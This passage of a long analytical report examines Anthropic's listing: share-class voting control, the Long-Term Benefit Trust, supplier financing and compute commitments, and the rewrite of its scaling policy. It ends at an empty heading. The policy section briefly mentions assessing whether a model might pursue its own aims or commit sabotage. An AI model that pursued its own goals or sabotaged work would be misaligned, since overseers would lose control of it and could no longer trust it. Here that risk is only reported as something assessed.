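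A hypothetical company borrows $1 billion through a note that converts into 10 million shares. At $100 a share, those shares are worth $1 billion. If the price rises to $500, they are worth $5 billion. The company must then show a $5 billion debt in its accounts and record the extra $4 billion as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash. Once the note converts, the debt disappears and the lender owns the 10 million shares. This reduces the other shareholders' stake in the company, but by the same amount whatever the share price.

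Anthropic recorded $72.4 billion of changes of this kind, on convertible notes and similar promises of future shares, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Its ordinary business lost $693 million over the half-year, although it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The remaining $7.7 billion or so must have come from other items outside day-to-day operations.

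So the headline loss is a poor guide to how badly Anthropic needs its next sale. Its compute commitments do add to that need, because it will have to pay them in cash.

### Five classes of share

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October describes five classes of common stock, and the differences between them are mostly about votes.

Class A shares are the ones the public can buy. Each has one vote and a claim on the company's profits and value, though Anthropic doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future. Together, Class A shares never carry more than 49.9% of the votes on general matters, however many there are.

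Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders. The shares give employees a vote on a few matters, which may include the future of the trust. They have no economic rights, so employees' wealth comes from other shares and options.

Founder LLC owns the only Class F share. The LLC's members are the chief executive Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; and their co-founders Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share has no claim on profits but always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues.

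Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann has no vote, though people often call him a co-founder, according to the prospectus.

Class N shares belong mainly to business partners such as cloud companies. They have the same economic rights as Class A shares but no votes, except where the law requires one. When a partner sells them to an unconnected buyer, they generally turn into Class A shares. (At OpenAI, confusingly, "Class N" is the name of the shares that let the Foundation appoint the company's directors.)

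The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds the single Class T share. According to the prospectus, this share "generally" gives the trustees the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. It carries no economic rights and no other voting rights.

### Three votes

Anthropic's board has seven seats. For three of them, if the trust's director leaves, the trustees agree on a replacement among themselves and vote their one share to elect that person. Founders and investors take no part.

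A fourth seat also counts as the trust's, and the trust has a majority only with that seat included. According to an Associated Press story in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, the trust nominates this director but can appoint or remove them only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. This is presumably why the prospectus uses the word "generally".

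Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can refuse the trust its fourth director. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but it exempts "controlled companies". According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies as one because the trust has so much power over its board. The trust's power therefore helped Amodei join the committee.

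Class A and Class F shareholders vote together to elect the other three directors. The Class F share carries 501 votes for every 499 carried by all the Class A shares combined, so the founders' candidate wins even if every outside investor votes against. If the founders split four to three, all 501 votes go to the candidate the four support. Each co-founder has between 241 and 245 million Class A shares, including options and some other rights, or about 1.3% of the company. Four co-founders who together own little more than 5% of Anthropic can therefore choose three of its directors.

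Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish the agreement that governs the trust. Even if every holder of Class A shares other than the founders supports the proposal, it fails if four founders oppose it. Anthropic warns buyers that they cannot change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". The fund's best options are to persuade the founders or to sell its shares and explain why.

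loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a reading of the company's charter on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous writer, describes how directors were elected shortly before the listing. A comparison shows who gained.

| Seats | Who filled them in early October 2026 | Who fills them after the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The trust | The trust |
| 1 | The trust | The trust, if the nominating committee consents |
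| 2 | Holders of common shares | Class A and Class F, with the founders in the majority |
| 1 | Holders of voting preferred shares, meaning investors | Class A and Class F, with the founders in the majority |

The investors lost a guaranteed seat, and the trust seems to have lost the freedom to choose who fills one of its own. The founders gained from both changes. However, the trust may have had less freedom before than the table suggests, because loops found references to an unpublished voting agreement that could have required it to choose directors in a particular way.

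### The trust since 2023

When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, its founders had all the usual powers of start-up founders and were promising to give some of them up. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* found it remarkable that they were ceding control of the board to outside experts. The trust could fill one of the board's five seats at first and was due to be able to fill three by 2027. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

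The design first drew public scrutiny that November, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not (TIME). A spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even with all its seats filled (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

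That is true of the trustees, but the trust was due to choose a majority of the board, and a majority can dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there too. She also said Anthropic wanted stability, and the scheme seems to fit that aim because it puts a layer of directors between the trustees and the chief executive.

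The trust made little use of its position in its first few years. Two of the original trustees left early. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. (Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.) For a time there were three trustees, and only one of the four members of Anthropic's board, Jay Kreps, held a seat that belonged to the trust.

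By April 2026 the trust had its majority, with four of seven directors. They were Kreps; Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kreps resigned in May, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. This left the board with three trust-appointed directors and three others. If they tied, the charter gave the deciding vote to the chief executive, unless he had a conflict of interest.

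For more than four months, then, Dario Amodei and the other two directors not elected by the trust could together have outvoted those it had elected. Boards seldom split along such lines, and the empty seat may have done no harm. Still, it is odd that trustees whose main job is to elect directors took so long to elect the one who gave them a majority.

The trust can have up to five trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

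Anthropic's charter, as it stood before the listing, also gives the trustees a right to advance notice of certain events. For example, the company must tell them before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, or before a majority of its shares changes hands. They can't veto either, but they have time to press their directors to do so. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much more direct power, because it can stop a model's release itself.

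### Who can overrule the trust

A trust offers little protection if shareholders can abolish it at will, so critics have long wanted to know who has that power at Anthropic. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, raised the concern that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published.

loops looked for such a power in the charter of autumn 2026 and did not find one. The charter did allow for turning the trust's special stock into ordinary shares, but only if the trust itself consented and large majorities of several share classes agreed. If shareholders had a way to dissolve the trust against its will, loops reasoned, it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

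Three weeks later Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded instead that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The two readings may both be right, because loops was describing the charter before the listing and expected Anthropic to amend it again just before the shares went on sale. The listing also introduced Class E shares, which give employees only votes on limited matters. Overruling the trust would be an obvious use for those votes.

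Mowshowitz's account is therefore the better guide to the company that now trades on Nasdaq. The founders and employees together, rather than outside investors, appear to have the power to overrule the trust. Dissolving the trust would be a bigger step, and it is unclear from the sources who could do it.

Anthropic has at least planned for the Class T share to disappear or pass to another holder, and says this planning preserves "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose if that happened. However, most directors would be chosen by people with a financial stake in the company.

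If Mowshowitz is right, the arrangement gives a formal vote to the same kind of alliance that brought Altman back at OpenAI. Founders and employees who disliked the trust's decisions could outvote it without threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff had to do when they said they would go to Microsoft. The founders would still need the employees' consent. Many employees joined because of Anthropic's stance on safety and might refuse to help override a trust that was trying to enforce it, though the vote could also affect the value of their own shares.

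### How founder control ends

The founders' majority ends about three years after fewer than three co-founders remain with the company, according to the Los Angeles Times. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, citing The Information, had earlier reported that the majority depended on three founders keeping a minimum number of shares. The Los Angeles Times account is probably more reliable because it was based on the prospectus itself, though both conditions may apply.

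The founders' control can become more concentrated before it ends. Directing the Class F share takes four founders while all seven remain, three when five remain, and two when three remain. If the fifth founder to leave did so in March 2030, the share would keep its 50.1% until about March 2033. If only the remaining founders have a say, two people would direct it for those three years, or one person if another left. Investors who are comfortable with control by a committee of seven may be less comfortable with control by one or two people.

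Once the Class F share is gone, the directors will be divided into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, and one group will come up for election each year. This would slow a hostile takeover. A buyer of most of the Class A shares could win the three seats that ordinary shareholders elect, but only as each term ended, and the trust would still have its own seats.

Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will then run Anthropic, which may be the best argument for having a trust. Founders retire, fall out or change their minds, and in most companies their shares end up with people who care only about the price. At Anthropic, the trustees are supposed to inherit much of the founders' power, but they will have had little practice at using it against anyone.

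### Whether the structure protects the mission

Anthropic argues that its founders are, in the prospectus's words, "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that they can't be good stewards if shareholders can replace them. It warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term.

The protection against outside investors looks very strong. Suppose a large fund wants Anthropic to release a model that both the founders and the trustees consider unsafe. The fund can't elect a director, pass a proposal or take over the company. It can sell its shares and push the price down, but Anthropic has just raised $79 billion, so it can wait a long time before it needs to sell more shares.

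It is much weaker if the founders want to release the model and the trustees object. The trustees can't block the release or dismiss Dario Amodei. They can argue with the directors and replace three of them, but they need a fourth vote for a majority, and a committee that the founders probably control must agree to any change in the fourth director's seat. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, says in La Nación that removing directors would take effort and that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority". Even if the trustees managed it, the founders might turn to the employees to overrule them.

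So the outcome depends heavily on whether the seven founders keep caring about safety as they say they do. After the listing, each had shares worth more than $18 billion, even at $78 a share. If delaying a model cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, each would lose about $1.8 billion. They have pledged to give away 80%, so about $1.4 billion of that loss would fall on charities and $360 million on the founder, who would still have more than $3 billion. It's hard to believe that losing $360 million would decide whether someone so rich supported a delay.

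Their sense of mission may be a stronger reason to hurry. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A founder who thinks the world is safer with Anthropic ahead can defend a risky release as a service to humanity, much as OpenAI's directors could. Anthropic's gifts to charity will also grow with its success. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the company plans to put 5% of its shares in the fund and may add 2% for every 50% rise in its value above a set level.

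Employees, whose votes the founders would need to overrule the trust, are more likely to care about the share price. Many have most of their wealth in Anthropic, and before the listing they could sell shares only when the company arranged it. National Law Review counts about 23 dates or events on which holders may become free to sell. A safety decision that lowers the price just before one of those dates could cost a researcher the price of a house.

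The trustees have no such worries, but critics doubt that they know enough about AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that at least one director the trust chose has shown no visible concern about extreme risks from AI. The criticism has some force, since Christiano, the trustee with the deepest knowledge of the technical problem, left in 2024.

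Trustees who only choose directors may not need to be AI researchers. Bernanke has made unpopular decisions under pressure from politicians and markets, and Narasimhan, who sits with Liddell on the board's safety and risk committee, runs a company that must test its products before selling them. But somebody has to be able to tell when the founders' technical assurances are wrong. OpenAI's safety committee has Kolter and Christiano for that. The trust would have to hire such people or find them for the board, and the seat that was vacant from May would have been a good one to fill with someone who has that expertise.

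The trust is also hard to judge from outside because so few of its rules are public. In October 2026 loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, and thought the listing might lead to their release. The prospectus did reveal much that outsiders had been guessing at for three years, including the condition on the fourth seat. That condition changed what "a majority of the board" means, which is a good argument for publishing the rest.

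Secrecy might matter less if outsiders could enforce the trustees' or directors' duties in court. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as a Delaware purpose trust, which serves an aim and has no named beneficiaries who could complain that the trustees had neglected them. Anthropic also never had to ask an attorney general's permission to stop being a charity, so California and Delaware had no chance to bargain for promises like the 20 they got from OpenAI.

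The listing has made it easier for shareholders to sue over the balancing duty, since they now need only $2 million of stock, about 24,100 shares at the listing price. They are at least as likely to sue because the company was too careful as because it was not careful enough. Gadinis puts more hope in publicity than in lawsuits. A listed company has to answer questions from analysts and reporters every quarter, and he thinks Anthropic will want to answer them well because it needs investors' trust.

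## Cloud and chip companies as investors, suppliers and rivals

Outside shareholders can't win a vote at Anthropic, but some of them own the machines that Claude runs on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are strategic investors that own part of the company, sell it computing and compete with it. Anthropic wrote in a draft prospectus that these roles give the three companies incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report published by CNA. A supplier without a vote can still make caution expensive for a developer through its loan terms, its chip supply or its rights to resell the developer's models.

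### How an investment comes back as sales

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares in a developer, giving it a 10% stake and valuing the developer at $100 billion. As part of the deal, the developer agrees to buy $8 billion of computing from the cloud company over four years, which adds $2 billion a year to the cloud company's reported sales. The developer trains a better model on the new machines, wins customers and sells more shares at a valuation of $300 billion. The cloud company's stake has shrunk to 9%, but it is now worth $27 billion. The cloud company can report a $17 billion gain without selling a share, and the developer can spend the money it just raised on more computing.

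Critics call this circular financing, and the real deals follow the same pattern. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia offered to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and The Tech Portal puts Amazon's stake at more than $100 billion at the listing price.

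Circular deals, in which suppliers fund their customers' purchases from them, may make demand for computing look larger than it is. Such a deal doesn't prove that demand is inflated, because a customer who borrows from a supplier may have wanted the goods anyway. The more important questions are whether the developer could have paid without the supplier's money and whether its own customers want its products.

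Anthropic passes both tests so far. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion from customers and spent about $9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion from investors of every kind. Suppliers' money also can't account for most of what Anthropic has promised to buy. Amazon has invested or offered at most $48 billion, less than half of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud.

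But customer demand explains only part of the computing Anthropic buys. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that $2.4 billion of the half-year's compute bill went on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. With the second sum, Anthropic is betting on future customers. If the bet fails, the cloud companies will have built data centres for demand that never came, whoever paid for them.

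### What American and British regulators found

The most detailed official evidence on these deals comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over their agreements and internal documents, using a power that lets it study a market without suspecting anyone of an offence. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) the following January. The staff removed many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often learn that at least one partner had a certain right, but not which one.

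All three partnerships required the developer to spend a large part of the partner's investment on that partner's cloud. According to public reports that the staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested. One cloud company had claimed publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but the internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

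Another cloud company wrote that it risked little by building machines for its partner, an AI developer, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the developer ran out of money. So a cloud company can afford to invest in a developer that an ordinary investor would consider too risky.

Some partners also had exclusive or preferential rights. OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider from 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed this in 2023. In at least one partnership, the developer couldn't release a new model through its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. Such a term could make a cautious release harder, because a developer that wanted to try a risky model on a few of its own customers might have to offer it through the partner at the same time. The developer could presumably still withhold the model from everybody.

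The partners learned a great deal about the developers. At least one saw customer counts and weekly revenue trends, at least one received advance notice of important decisions, and in at least one partnership engineers from each company could work inside the other. One partner planned to train its own models on the output of the developer's models. Another described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. A rival that received advance notice of a delay to a developer's model could use the time to win over the developer's customers.

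Developers would also find it hard to leave their cloud provider. Amazon and Google rent out their AI chips only through their own clouds, and engineers must rewrite some of their software to use a different kind of chip. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later.

The FTC staff didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they wrote that a judgement on competition would need evidence from other companies. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that the partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. Two commissioners supported the report only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The contracts have grown since then, and Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon is now more than 25 times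 the $4 billion in the study.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked whether the partnerships amounted to mergers and closed its reviews without blocking any of them. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's British business was too small for the Amazon deal to qualify for review. Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since taken control, so there was no new merger to review. Merger law applies to changes in control, and a developer can come to depend heavily on a supplier without one.

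### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

Microsoft had the most influence over OpenAI while it was OpenAI's only cloud provider. It built one of the world's five largest publicly disclosed supercomputers for OpenAI alone. The investor Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, and Microsoft later had an observer at OpenAI's board meetings until July 2024.

Microsoft also had the right to use OpenAI's technology. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". This made Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff much more credible, because they could have kept using much of the same technology. Microsoft would have lost relatively little if the nonprofit's directors had refused to give way.

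Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had reached it. The board could therefore, at least on paper, withhold OpenAI's most powerful systems from its largest investor. Doing so would have hurt OpenAI, which still needed Microsoft's computers.

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their exclusive arrangement in January 2025. OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere, but Microsoft had the right of first refusal. In October 2025, alongside OpenAI's recapitalisation, Microsoft gave up that right and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. They also changed the AGI clause so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue until 2032 even if the panel confirmed the claim.

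These changes gave OpenAI more choice of suppliers, but its nonprofit lost a safeguard. Previously, if the board thought a new system was too powerful for commercial use, it could try to end Microsoft's claim to it by declaring AGI. The October 2025 agreement let Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models after such a declaration, subject to safety guardrails. The Foundation's safety committee could still stop the release of a dangerous model.

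### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic never gave any supplier the position Microsoft had at OpenAI, but it has signed contracts of a similar size with several. The SpaceXAI figure below comes from Mint's account of the October prospectus, and the other figures come from the Reuters report on the September draft.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | How the deal can end early |
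| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | A material breach by Amazon |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion by July 2033 | Anthropic must pay any shortfall in its spending |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion from November 2026 to May 2033 | A material breach by Microsoft that it fails to put right |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | A default by either side |
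| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side |

Anthropic must pay the minimums even if it uses less computing. If it used only $80 billion of Amazon's computing by 2036, it would still owe Amazon the other $30 billion.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is much easier to leave. It began in May 2026 at $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $45 billion over three years, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). It could be worth nearly three times as much by October. Anthropic can end the contract if sales are poor, but SpaceX tells its investors that it can use its capacity for Grok, which competes with Claude.

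Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $518 billion to $895.4 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the estimates use different dates and mix fixed obligations with spending that may never happen. According to the Reuters report, about 80% of the $518 billion is spending that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the machines. The highest figure comes from the amended November prospectus and covers purchases and leases until 2045. It equals about 13 years of sales at the third quarter's pace. The earlier total of roughly $800 billion equalled about 25 years of sales at the first half's pace, so revenue has recently grown faster than the commitments.

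Broadcom has the most complicated relationship with Anthropic. It supplies equipment based on Google's chip designs and can lend Anthropic money to pay the rent on it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). On 20 November it also became a shareholder. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic can pay Broadcom with up to $42 billion of convertible notes instead of cash. The 9% interest compounds, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay that in cash either, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

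Those terms get worse for Anthropic if it misses certain revenue conditions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays a Fortune report, the rate then rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price. If Anthropic owed $20 billion on the notes, the higher rate would add $800 million a year in interest. If the holder converted that $20 billion, it would get shares worth about $23.5 billion, at the other shareholders' expense.

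A supplier's loan can therefore directly affect safety decisions. In the hypothetical case of a delay that costs $5 billion in sales and avoids $10 billion of expected harm, the company had to give strangers' losses a weight of about 0.47 to choose the delay. If the lost sales also made it miss a revenue condition and pay $800 million more in interest, that weight would rise to about 0.56. This would be true even if Broadcom had no opinion about the model. Rijo reports that Google can similarly tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. How much pressure such terms create depends on how close Anthropic is to missing them.

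Broadcom would also lose money if Anthropic failed. In October a group of financiers agreed to fund a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment, which a new company will lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the total to $29 billion, and the financiers would lose the remaining $11 billion. In the same UA.News report, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, says that guarantees like this may protect individual lenders but concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

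### The $26 billion private placement

At the listing, seven of these partners and suppliers bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. According to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*, Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each, and the chip designer AMD $2.5 billion. Microsoft, Broadcom and the memory-chip maker Micron agreed to buy $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC the remaining $500 million.

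The investors all received non-voting Class N shares. The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to spend part of the proceeds of its listing on computing, so some of the money will return to the companies that invested it.

Still, the placement adds less to the circle than its size suggests. It is about 2% of Anthropic's value, and Google's part was not entirely new money. Zinner says Google had already offered Anthropic another $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and the share purchase cut this to $10 billion. Anthropic therefore received $10 billion sooner and without having to meet those conditions, which probably gives it more freedom than the old arrangement did.

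The purchases may also have helped the listing because public investors who see Google and Nvidia each buying $10 billion of shares may take it as a sign that well-informed companies think the price is fair. But Nvidia also profits when Anthropic buys computers that use Nvidia chips, so it might pay a higher price for the shares than an investor that sells nothing to Anthropic would.

### What a pause in sales would cost

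The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, so the commitments slightly exceed a year's revenue, even before staff pay. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so it had no operating profit to put aside.

Anthropic's reserves are much larger. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the private placement. Together these come to about $249 billion. The $117 billion is more than the amounts announced on the day of the listing, probably because the banks used their option to sell extra shares.

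Suppose Anthropic stopped all sales, kept paying for its machines and received no new financing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, so the example uses that figure for the second year.

| | Without the listing money | With the listing money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserves at the start | $132 billion | $249 billion |
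| After one year without sales | $62 billion | $179 billion |
| After two years without sales | $41 billion short | $76 billion |

The table leaves out wages, taxes and anything Anthropic has spent since September. It also assumes that Anthropic keeps every contract, although the company could end its SpaceXAI contract by giving notice. Even so, the listing seems to have given Anthropic about an extra year in an extreme case.

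If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons, it could go on selling its older ones. If the delay reduced its revenue by a tenth for one quarter, it would lose $1.7 billion, less than 1% of its reserves. Its computers wouldn't be idle either, because customers and research share one pool of computing, and Anthropic says customers already want more than it can supply. It could move any spare capacity to safety research or to training the next model.

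So Anthropic can withstand a delay financially more easily than most companies with such large debts. The commitments matter more if sales stay low after the delay. Google's financing could then shrink and Broadcom's could become more expensive when Anthropic most needed both.

### Dependence without control

The partners have little formal control over the developers, and none of them can order a developer to release a model. Amazon can't own more than 12% of Anthropic, and it has no vote, board seat or board observer. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI but can't dismiss its board.

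Amazon, Google and Microsoft matter more to Anthropic as suppliers of computing and distributors of Claude than as investors. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $7.8 billion, came through the three companies' clouds. A cloud company could seriously hurt Anthropic's sales by recommending its own model to customers, even if its contract with Anthropic stayed the same. Google also designs some of the chips that Broadcom supplies to Anthropic, so Anthropic still depends on Google when it buys from Broadcom.

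The partners wouldn't necessarily push for a reckless release. If holding back a model cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Google would lose more than $10 billion on its stake but might win customers for Gemini, its own model. Google would also suffer if an accident with Claude led to tough rules for every developer. Broadcom and Nvidia have simpler interests, because they make money when Anthropic buys more equipment.

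Anthropic argues that it doesn't rely on any one cloud or chip company. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and uses its own software to move work between them. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes another plan, Anthropic Direct, in which the company leases its own machines and others provide the buildings and power. Anthropic also says the listing may give it more choice of equipment and funding.

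Anthropic's multiple suppliers, cash reserves and leases protect it well against a single supplier that objects to its decisions. If Microsoft disliked a safety decision, Anthropic could move some work to other clouds and pay for it from reserves. Broadcom can't cancel Anthropic's leases unless Anthropic defaults. This protection is weaker when computing is scarce, because Anthropic has no large spare supply and would have to turn customers away if it lost a major partner. It also doesn't counter the suppliers' shared interest in Anthropic growing quickly, which would earn all of them more money. Holding its own leases has also given Anthropic more fixed bills to pay.

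There is much less evidence that partners have affected safety decisions than that they could. The FTC asked the companies about influence over product launches, but in its published report it described consultation rights in general terms and said that partners used them to varying degrees. Microsoft's part in Altman's return isn't clear evidence either, since the dispute may not have been about safety.

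OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint board to review the safety of major releases. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft at first denied this, then admitted it in 2024. The test was small, and the board later approved it. But Microsoft could bypass the review without pressuring OpenAI, because the partnership had already given it the model.

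## Decisions in 2026 when safety and revenue conflicted

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of a company's stated mission comes if the public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic and OpenAI each faced that test several times in 2026.

A cautious decision should be credited to a company's structure only if the structure explains it better than other causes do. A company may also hold back a model because it has just had an accident, because regulators are watching, or because the model isn't good enough to sell.

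### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards Anthropic needed before it could train or release a model with each of them. If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", in words quoted by PC Gamer.

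Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy now has two lists. One sets out what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The other sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, which Anthropic had previously treated as its own obligation.

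Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and Anthropic had more powerful models by the time the studies finished.

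A pause does less good if a competitor goes ahead anyway, as in the invented case of the $5 billion delay. Anthropic's policy goes further and says that if the company fell behind, less responsible developers might take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. A pause could then increase the total risk, and concern for strangers would not justify it. This may be true, but Anthropic could use the same argument to reject almost any pause as long as one careless rival kept going, and Anthropic decides which rivals count as careless.

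The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But Anthropic admits in its public log of the policy's versions that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). If a model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue its own aims. Two weeks after the judgement on Opus 4.6, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed this requirement.

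That obligation by itself would have been a small burden, since it only required Anthropic to write a document, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Anthropic benefited more from no longer risking having to stop during its fastest growth.

The promise was weaker than it looked from the start. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version also allowed this if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't keep. However, they also say that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Mowshowitz is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic has basically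 replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable.

Under earlier versions of the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for it proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. A safety framework that the board can change binds a developer only as long as the board wants it to, so Anthropic's governance didn't stop the company from dropping its most expensive promise.

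The trustees did gain some powers under the new policy. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it went ahead with its models. If part of the reason is that a model adds little to existing risk, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Since 29 April the trustees have also been able to ask for an outside review of these reports, and they must approve the reviewers. Approving reports is the closest the trust comes to having a say over a release, but its approval is required only when Anthropic uses that reason, and Anthropic could remove the requirement in the next version of the policy.

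### The Pentagon's terms

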